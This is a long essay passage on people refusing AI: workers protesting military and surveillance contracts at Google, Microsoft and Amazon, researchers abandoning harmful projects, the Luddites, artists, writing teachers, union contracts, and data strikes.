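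Refusal may also have done harm. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The military had not used Maven for the strike. A member of the Maven team thought the software would have saved them, and he blamed Google's resistance for delaying it. Nobody can test that claim. Kraus notes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, though the software later improved.

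Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025 (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025), less than seven years after making it.

### Dismissals and contracts since 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract bars both companies from shutting off their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Workers therefore had little chance of getting the concession that Google's staff had won in 2018. In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins against the contract, and the organisers later put the total at about 50. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter that year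 asking Google to drop its military contracts.

Microsoft's workers won more, but some said the company had fired them for protesting at its 50th anniversary event in April 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest*). That August it fired four more, including two who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith (The Times of Israel, *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*).

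The same month, *The Guardian* and two partner publications revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing and analysing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Workers had been protesting for more than a year, but the decision came seven weeks after the news reports, so publicity probably mattered more than the risk of losing staff. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still sells the ministry other products.

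In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, with no Google veto over particular uses. The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that about 1,000 employees signed a letter against the deal. About one in 20 employees signed the earlier Maven letter, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed about 85,000 people. Alphabet now employs around 190,000, so only about one in 190 signed the new letter. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

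Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists where they once organised. Some staff hadn't heard of the letter. Job security seems to have worried more of them, since 4,500 signed a petition for protection against layoffs that July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018. The Next Web contrasts the few million dollars at stake then with a classified AI market now worth tens of billions.

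Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, first looked for ways to end Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security after federal immigration officers killed Alex Pretti in January. Google had already ignored a large petition about those contracts. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes sending the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would limit military uses. Senior policy staff never replied, and Turner left in June. Meanwhile, DeepMind's British staff had asked the company to recognise two unions, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They wanted to end American and Israeli military use of Google's AI.

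Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on saving energy in electricity grids, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over current contracts rather than fear that AI might turn against humanity. She then criticised Google publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage it. In November a Google executive told British staff that the company wouldn't enforce that clause against former employees. Liguori had made it easier for others to speak, but the Pentagon contract was unchanged.

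In November 2026, a group of Amazon workers began a petition to stop the company selling face recognition to Israel. According to Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, the petition followed a *Guardian* report that Israeli forces had run 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians through Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. Amazon staff had objected to police use of the same product in 2018. The company suspended sales to police in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and later extended the suspension indefinitely, but it did not cover foreign armies.

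### Research that ends in "do not build"

Academic researchers have more freedom than employees to decide that a system shouldn't exist, but they depend on publications, and a tool is easier to publish than a decision not to make one. In 2011 Eric Baumer and Six Silberman proposed that designers ask, before starting, whether a low-technology or non-technological approach would work as well, whether the technology might cause more trouble than the situation it is meant to improve, and whether it solves the actual problem or only a version that a computer can handle. Most fairness audits begin after someone has answered or skipped these questions.

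Fairness researchers took up the point. In 2019 Andrew Selbst, Janet Vertesi and three colleagues described a "solutionism trap", in which researchers never consider that the best solution might not involve technology. The same year, Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made the argument as satire. They imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into food, found that it treated groups unequally, and made it fairer, more accountable and more transparent without questioning its purpose. The fairness researchers' 2020 conference had a session called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy".

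Satire depends on readers already agreeing about the example. In 2023, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues offered a more usable test for systems that predict what a person will do and then act on the prediction. They listed seven common flaws, one of which is that a system can predict an outcome without showing which intervention would change it. They argued that developers should have to answer these objections before using such a system. A court considering the COMPAS risk-assessment tool could apply this test without first agreeing to abolish prisons.

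Some researchers have stopped a line of work or called on others to stop. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, widely used software for detecting objects in images. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. That June, Cathy O'Neil and nine other mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with police departments, and named PredPol, a predictive policing company, as an example of such work.

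Also in 2020, more than 2,000 people signed a letter against publishing research that claimed to predict from a photograph whether someone was a criminal. Barabas helped organise the letter. The university behind the software had advertised it as having "no racial bias", but the signatories objected to the aim itself, because courts and police decide who counts as a criminal. The publisher, Springer, said it would not publish the paper and that reviewers had already rejected it, so the letter may have had no effect on that decision.

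Conferences and funders have rules that can stop a harmful project, but few that reward researchers for abandoning one. In 2020 NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that had hosted the fairness workshop, began requiring authors to describe the possible harm from their work, and it sent some papers to ethics reviewers. Stanford University's AI institute steps in earlier, withholding grants until applicants have described the risks to society and a panel has discussed how to reduce them. Both processes are mostly designed to improve projects. A researcher who spends a year on a prototype and concludes that nobody should use it still has to find a journal that will publish that conclusion.

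An example from climate research shows how a funder can give that conclusion some force. In 2011 a British research council made funding for an outdoor geoengineering test conditional on a review partway through the project. The test would only have pumped water up a hose to a balloon. The review panel asked for more work on the test's social implications, and the council postponed it. The project's leader cancelled the test the next year, citing a patent dispute and the lack of rules for such experiments, but the laboratory research continued. A risk-score project could have a similar review after researchers have interviewed the people who would be scored and before anyone trains a model.

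### Whether someone else will build it

The main objection to all these refusals is that somebody else will do the work. Whether that is true depends more on how many qualified people the project can do without than on how many engineers oppose it. Suppose a project needs ten specialists. If 1,000 people could do the job and 90% of them refuse, 100 are still available. If only 15 could do it, six refusals are enough to leave the project short.

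| Refusal | Who could take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redmon leaves computer vision, 2020 | Anyone, since the code was public | Other programmers released the next version two months later |
| Google leaves Maven, 2018–19 | Several companies | The work continued, but Google avoided weapons work for several years |
| Microsoft cuts off Unit 8200, 2025 | Other cloud companies | The unit appears to have moved its data before the cut-off |
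| Anthropic rejects Pentagon terms, 2026 | A few AI companies | Replacement was slow, but seven rivals signed |

Microsoft's case fits the objection best. According to the reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 moved the phone calls out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's. Several companies can sell storage at short notice, so one supplier's refusal was mainly an inconvenience.

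The objection is weaker where skill is scarce. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and turned to its rivals, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he couldn't easily switch on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon but didn't stop it, and several companies agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected.

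A single employee can also be hard to replace. Turner thinks that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the 2026 deal by threatening to leave, and guesses that he never made the threat. Dean left by early August, though Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), acknowledges that no public information connects the departure with the deal. Google had already signed by then, and Liguori was still protesting against the contract in October. An irreplaceable employee has the most influence before a company signs. Engineers may also be getting easier to replace, since AI now does much of their coding.

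Publicity and rules can make a refusal matter even when the people refusing are easy to replace. The Maven protesters embarrassed Google into adopting a policy that bound all its staff, including those who would gladly have done the work. Amazon's suspension of police sales worked the same way, although rivals such as Clearview AI went on selling face recognition to police. A company can also withdraw its rule, as Google did, while a city's ban is harder to reverse and applies to every supplier.

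People may also have reason to refuse when they know that refusing won't stop the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs a job but opposes chemical and biological weapons. He is offered a job developing them, and if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who cares only about results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's particular responsibility for his own actions. His argument justifies George's refusal, but refusing does not protect the people whom the other chemist's weapons might kill.

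George's case also raises the possibility that careful people do more good by staying. Turner's experience counts against this at Google, where the final contract had no binding safeguards despite years of work by staff who cared about them. He doubts that Hassabis's presence averted something worse but concedes that it might have, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had.

The more power people have to stop a project by refusing, the more others can fairly ask who gave them the right to decide. An engineer who declines to work on a weapon doesn't overrule an elected government, which can hire someone else, but a few irreplaceable people could overrule it by refusing together. Turner himself wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because he no longer trusts individuals to hold firm. Legislation would also bind the rivals who would otherwise take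 over the work. For military AI, though, Congress would have to impose it on the government's own defence department.

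## Artists, writers and teachers who decline generative AI

It is easier to choose not to use generative AI than to avoid a police camera or, as a defendant, to decline a COMPAS risk score. But people who never use generative AI may still have helped to make it, because companies trained their models on writing and pictures copied from the web, mostly without asking. They may also lose work to people who do use it.

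The harms that critics name have changed too. Campaigners against LASER and SyRI objected to what officials did with a score. Huck magazine's October 2026 feature *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports complaints about scraped art and writing, poorly paid and often traumatic work training the software, lost jobs, and data centres' electricity use. *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), an open letter to Dutch universities, adds deskilling, meaning the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

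The dispute over the copying is about whether it was wrong or unlawful. The early evidence on lost work is mixed. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, but those who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. Xiang Hui and colleagues found a smaller effect on the freelancing site Upwork, where people in the most exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month after ChatGPT appeared. The software has improved greatly since both studies.

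Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested for deskilling among nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse than them in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of this harm. Both critics of AI in schools and teachers who favour its careful use can cite the study.

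One person who stops using generative AI saves little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini software used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Someone who gave up 20 such requests a day would save about 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to boil a full kettle about ten times. Video and long automated tasks use far more, and the estimate excludes training. The environmental objection is stronger against building new data centres, which town councils, unlike individual users, can refuse.

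### What the Luddites broke

People who decline AI are often called Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers, and the first of them, in the Midlands, knitted stockings on hand-powered frames, a two-century-old design. Most rented their frames from merchants called hosiers. By 1811, war had cut exports and bread was expensive. Some hosiers were lowering pay and hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship. They also used wide frames to make cloth that workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings, which soon fell apart.

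In March 1811 knitters began smashing frames at Arnold, near Nottingham, and the attacks spread that winter. The knitters sent threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. They often broke the frames of hosiers who paid below the customary rate and spared those of neighbours who paid it. The law banned unions at the time, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called these attacks "collective bargaining by riot".

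The popular defence of the Luddites, that they had nothing against machines, is truer of Nottinghamshire than of the north. In Yorkshire, croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked trimming machines, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills with power looms.

The knitters also sought help from Parliament, where a bill to regulate their trade passed the House of Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. That year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled counties. Defenders of Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire fatally shot two attackers that April, and Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, later that month. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The last wave of attacks ended after an 1816 raid on a lace factory in Loughborough, for which the authorities executed several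 more men.

In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant presents the Luddites as workers who fought employers for using machines to impoverish them, and compares them with gig workers and people whose jobs AI threatens. Andi Zeisler, writing in Salon in July 2026, similarly describes the Luddite movement as a labour uprising whose victors portrayed the rebels as cranks.

Economic historians mostly accept that the Luddites understood their own interests. Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about 12%. But Carl Benedikt Frey points out that later generations gained enormously from mechanisation, so a Luddite victory might have left the Luddites' own descendants much poorer. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reply that those gains depended on workers winning votes and legal unions. The history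 therefore better supports bargaining over who benefits from a machine than stopping it permanently, although the gains came too late for croppers who were already 50 in 1812.

### Fifteen queer artists

In late 2023 somebody used AI to complete a painting that Keith Haring had deliberately left unfinished as a memorial to lives cut short by AIDS, and posted the result online. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) mention the backlash in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Between March and May 2024 they interviewed 15 people in the United States who identified as queer artists, for about an hour each. The artists' work ranged from fan fiction and crochet to video games.

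The researchers advertised for people with positive or negative views of generative AI, but mostly heard from critics. Nine of the 15 participants disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it, and only one used it more than rarely. One neutral artist had never used it, which may be non-use rather than refusal.

Many of the artists described their art as a gift or a way of finding other queer people, and thought AI companies had taken it without caring about the people who made it. One called using ChatGPT "almost a type of betrayal" of other writers and artists. Several worried more about employers who would use AI to cut jobs and shorten deadlines than about the software itself. One wanted artists to campaign for workers' rights instead of arguing over whether anyone should use AI.

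Some artists wouldn't use the software at all. Others kept it out of their art but used it for chores, like the science fiction writer who edited pitch letters with it. One artist had stopped posting art online and shared it only in person. Fan fiction writers put notices on their stories asking companies not to scrape them, though the artist who described this doubted that anyone would obey. Artists also looked for signs of AI in other people's pictures, such as the wrong number of fingers, and exposed those who hid their use of it.

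Refusing had drawbacks. An artist who shares work only in person reaches far fewer people, which matters because some of the interviewees first understood that they were queer through online fan communities. People who had drawn everything by hand were also publicly accused of using AI. Some fan artists now record themselves drawing, or adopt a more distinctive style, to protect themselves. Counting fingers to spot AI images was already unreliable in 2024 and is much less useful now that image software draws hands well.

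Taylor and colleagues suggest better tools against scraping, labels more detailed than "AI-generated", and software that makes only one image a week to encourage reflection. They warn that compulsory proof of authorship could become another form of surveillance. They interpret the artists' choices through the queer theorist José Esteban Muñoz, who saw refusal as a way of building another world. This interpretation suits the artist who gives pottery to friends, but may overstate the motives of someone who just finds AI pictures tacky.

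The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers found the artists through Reddit and Twitter. Nobody who gave an age was over 33, and none of the artists was Black. Only one lived mainly off art, so the study provides little evidence of how refusing AI affects illustrators whose clients expect work at AI speed.

### The right to refuse in a writing class

Among professions, college writing teachers have made the fullest case for refusal. *Refusing Generative AI in Writing Studies* (Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre, 2024), published in November 2024, is a guide built on ten premises. Its definition of refusal, which Hult (2025) circulated to a language education mailing list under the title *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, covers conscious refusals by individuals or groups "when and where we are able to do so". The guide proposes opting out until the products better fit the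 discipline's values.

Some of the premises come from long-standing arguments about teaching. The field had already objected to plagiarism-detection software and to the idea of one correct English, and critics of AI in the guide expect chatbots to make students' prose more alike. Other premises concern the environment, exploited workers and marketing that describes software as if it were human. In the podcast interview *Refusing AI*, Fernandes, McIntyre and colleagues say they don't want to police anyone. McIntyre's writing programme at the University of Arkansas lets teachers choose between forbidding AI and allowing limited use. She cares more about the rule that teachers may not put students' work into these tools.

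On 6 March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), a professional association of writing teachers, affirmed that students and teachers may refuse to use generative AI in writing classes. The resolution, in CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), asks teachers to disclose their own use of AI and, ideally, to offer alternative assignments that don't cut a student off from the class. It cites Simpson and Benjamin and describes refusal as a way to assert "sovereignty". Tuck and Yang had cautioned against this kind of borrowing.

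Teachers who use AI replied within weeks. *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026), a blog post by a writing teacher, describes a podcasting assignment that requires voice-generating software. The teacher could design a second assignment for a small class but doubts that anyone could do so for dozens of students. The post suggests that registrars mark courses that use AI so that students can avoid them. That would work for optional courses, but it wouldn't help a student whose only section of a required course uses the software.

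*The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026), another blog post, raises a more basic objection. It argues that teachers already choose their materials, so declining a tool is ordinary professional judgement, and calling it a right removes it from debate. It adds that academic freedom should protect teachers who want AI as much as those who don't. It also questions who is forcing teachers to use AI, citing a 2025 survey by the American Association of University Professors in which 15% of faculty said their institution required AI use, while 81% had to use course software with AI built in.

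This is a good criticism of the word "right", but the figures also support the refusers' case. Teachers can't easily judge a tool on its merits when it comes built into the software that holds the grades. In 2025, Ohio State University announced that all its undergraduates, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI. That is more than a nudge, even if it doesn't bind every writing teacher. In its undated *Open Letter on the State of AI in Arizona Higher Education*, the campus workers' union UCW Arizona accuses administrators of pressing staff and students to adopt untested tools.

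Other writing professors share many of these worries but want to teach critical use. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* argues that resistance can't prepare students for workplaces where AI is already common. It is less fair to its opponents, sorting colleagues' arguments under headings such as "Denial", "Anger" and "Depression", as if they were symptoms of grief. But it does identify a real weakness in arguments that depend on AI models staying bad. In a 2025 speech, Sano-Franchini said she didn't believe ChatGPT would ever get over its invented citations and similar failures. Models have improved a great deal since, and such arguments get weaker each year. Bastani's result doesn't depend on chatbots staying bad, since a better one could leave students with even less to practise.

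### Contracts

Teachers can cite a resolution to a dean, but they can't enforce it as they could a union contract. American film and television writers won the best-known contract terms on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if material they are given came from AI. Studios also can't treat software as the author of a script. This last term protects pay, because a studio could otherwise have a chatbot produce a draft and hire a writer at the lower rate for rewriting. Writers may still use AI if the company agrees. The two sides didn't settle whether studios could train software on scripts.

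Actors struck for 118 days the same year. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules requiring studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of them and to pay for its use. Studios must also notify the union and bargain before using a wholly artificial performer in a human role. Video game performers settled a separate strike in 2025 and won the right to suspend their consent during future strikes, so that employers can't replace striking actors with their digital copies.

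Both Hollywood unions reached new agreements in 2026 without striking. Union leaders said the actors' deal protected actors against synthetic performers (Dalton 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). About 19% of eligible members voted, and 91.42% of them approved the deal (SAG-AFTRA 2026, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*). In October, members also approved new television animation contracts (Ray 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The studios had asked for four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time to keep the same AI terms when the technology changes every few months.

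University staff are trying the same approach. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) describes how the faculty union at Rutgers University surveyed its members and in April 2026 proposed contract terms on control over technology, surveillance and openness about AI systems. The university had not agreed to them when Paris wrote.

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a studio outside the agreement can make a film without actors. Most illustrators work for themselves, and American competition law can treat freelancers who jointly set terms as price fixers. The Luddites had a similar problem under the laws against unions, though they risked hanging rather than a lawsuit.

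### Data strikes

People without an employer can still try to gain leverage over AI companies through a data strike, in which they delete or withhold data the companies need. Fan fiction writers have taken stories off the public web, and some have written obscene ones to spoil the training data, a tactic known as data poisoning.

In 2019, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated data strikes against software that recommends films, and found that large strikes could noticeably worsen its recommendations. Large language models are harder to damage this way. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power of −0.1. By that formula, a strike that removed a tenth of the text would raise the error by about 1%, and one that removed half would raise it by about 7%. The strikers would also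 need to remove copies that companies already hold.

People who hold scarce data have more bargaining power. Te Hiku Media's recordings of elders have no substitute, so a company that wants good Māori speech software has a reason to negotiate. A novelist has less power because one writer's backlist is a tiny part of the English on the web. News publishers have an advantage over both because they produce new material every day and can block the programs that collect it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in the year to 2024, websites put about 5% of the text in one widely used training collection off limits, but more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

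A platform may also side with the AI company against its own users. When the programmers' site Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to supply OpenAI with its content, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters.

Poisoning training data takes fewer people. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, which makes barely noticeable changes to a picture that cause a model trained on it to learn the wrong thing. In their tests, about 100 altered pictures were enough to spoil an image generator's output for a single subject. In 2025 another group published LightShed, a program that detects and removes such changes. Tools like Nightshade may therefore fail to protect artists if companies clean their data.

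### A billion users and three objections

Personal refusal can change a classroom, a magazine or a fan community, but it can hardly change the market when so many people use AI. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and if a million of them stopped, it would lose less than 0.1% of its users. Writing Commons' *Writing With AI* cites a British survey from early 2025 in which 92% of students used AI. This counts against Fernandes's suspicion that teachers overestimate students' use, though the survey doesn't measure how many students would rather not use it.

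The first objection is that refusal is a privilege. In *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI*, the teacher asks how at-will staff can refuse when the curriculum requires AI, and blames the tenured professors who drafted the resolution for overlooking them. In *A Principled Stand Against #AI #EduSky* (2024), an educator responding to the original guide calls it "ivory towerish" but likes parts of it.

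Fernandes and colleagues answer that people differ in how free they are to refuse, and their definition allows for this. A teacher with an insecure job therefore isn't blamed for using AI, but refusing it is no safer for her. The artists' study also supports the objection that refusal is a privilege, since only one of the 15 artists depended on art for a living. But dislike of AI isn't limited to privileged people. In a survey of American adults by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, nonbinary, transgender and disabled people were more negative about AI than others. The privilege is being able to act on that dislike, and contracts such as the screenwriters' extend that ability to people who have little power individually.

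The second objection is that people who refuse AI leave the decisions about it to enthusiasts. In February 2026 the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the CCCC's parent body, brought about three dozen educators to Los Angeles to draft guidance on responsible classroom use of AI. NCTE acknowledged a grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and selected 60 teachers to develop the guidance further (NCTE, 2026). People who reject AI outright would have found it hard to shape guidance on how to use it.

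The refusers reply that they did take part. An 11-member CCCC committee, whose members held a range of views on AI, wrote a primer for students and guidelines for teachers. In *How NCTE Effectively Shut Down AI Resistance, Before Shutting Down CCCC* (2026), Sano-Franchini, Adisa and colleagues say that NCTE's leaders delayed and obstructed both documents for almost a year. On 24 July 2026 NCTE dissolved the CCCC, citing its finances, falling participation and governance. Sano-Franchini and colleagues suspect other motives, but offer no direct evidence that AI was one. Their experience at least shows that people who decline to use a product can still help write the rules for it, but that they have little power on a committee that someone else can close.

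The third objection is the most serious morally, because some disabled people gain more from AI than other people do. Software can describe a photograph to a blind person, or turn a few dictated words into a formal letter for someone who finds typing painful. Cynthia Bennett and colleagues found that disabled artists used generative AI to work in new media and to help with writing, but limited their use to fit their own ethics. A friend could do some of this, and Taylor and colleagues recommend designing for mutual support instead of reliance on AI. But a blind person who wants to read a medicine label at midnight may not want to wake a friend.

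Refusers answer that they are defending a choice. The CCCC resolution affirms a right to refuse, doesn't tell anyone else to stop using AI, and opposes punishing students who use it. That answer is sufficient for the resolution, but communities that refuse together often make rules for everyone. An art contest that bans all AI will exclude a painter who dictates her entry form to a chatbot, unless the organisers specify which uses they mean. Some teachers have returned to handwritten essays in class to keep AI out, which penalises students who can't write by hand for an hour. A teacher who offers an alternative to students who refuse AI could also offer one to students who need it.
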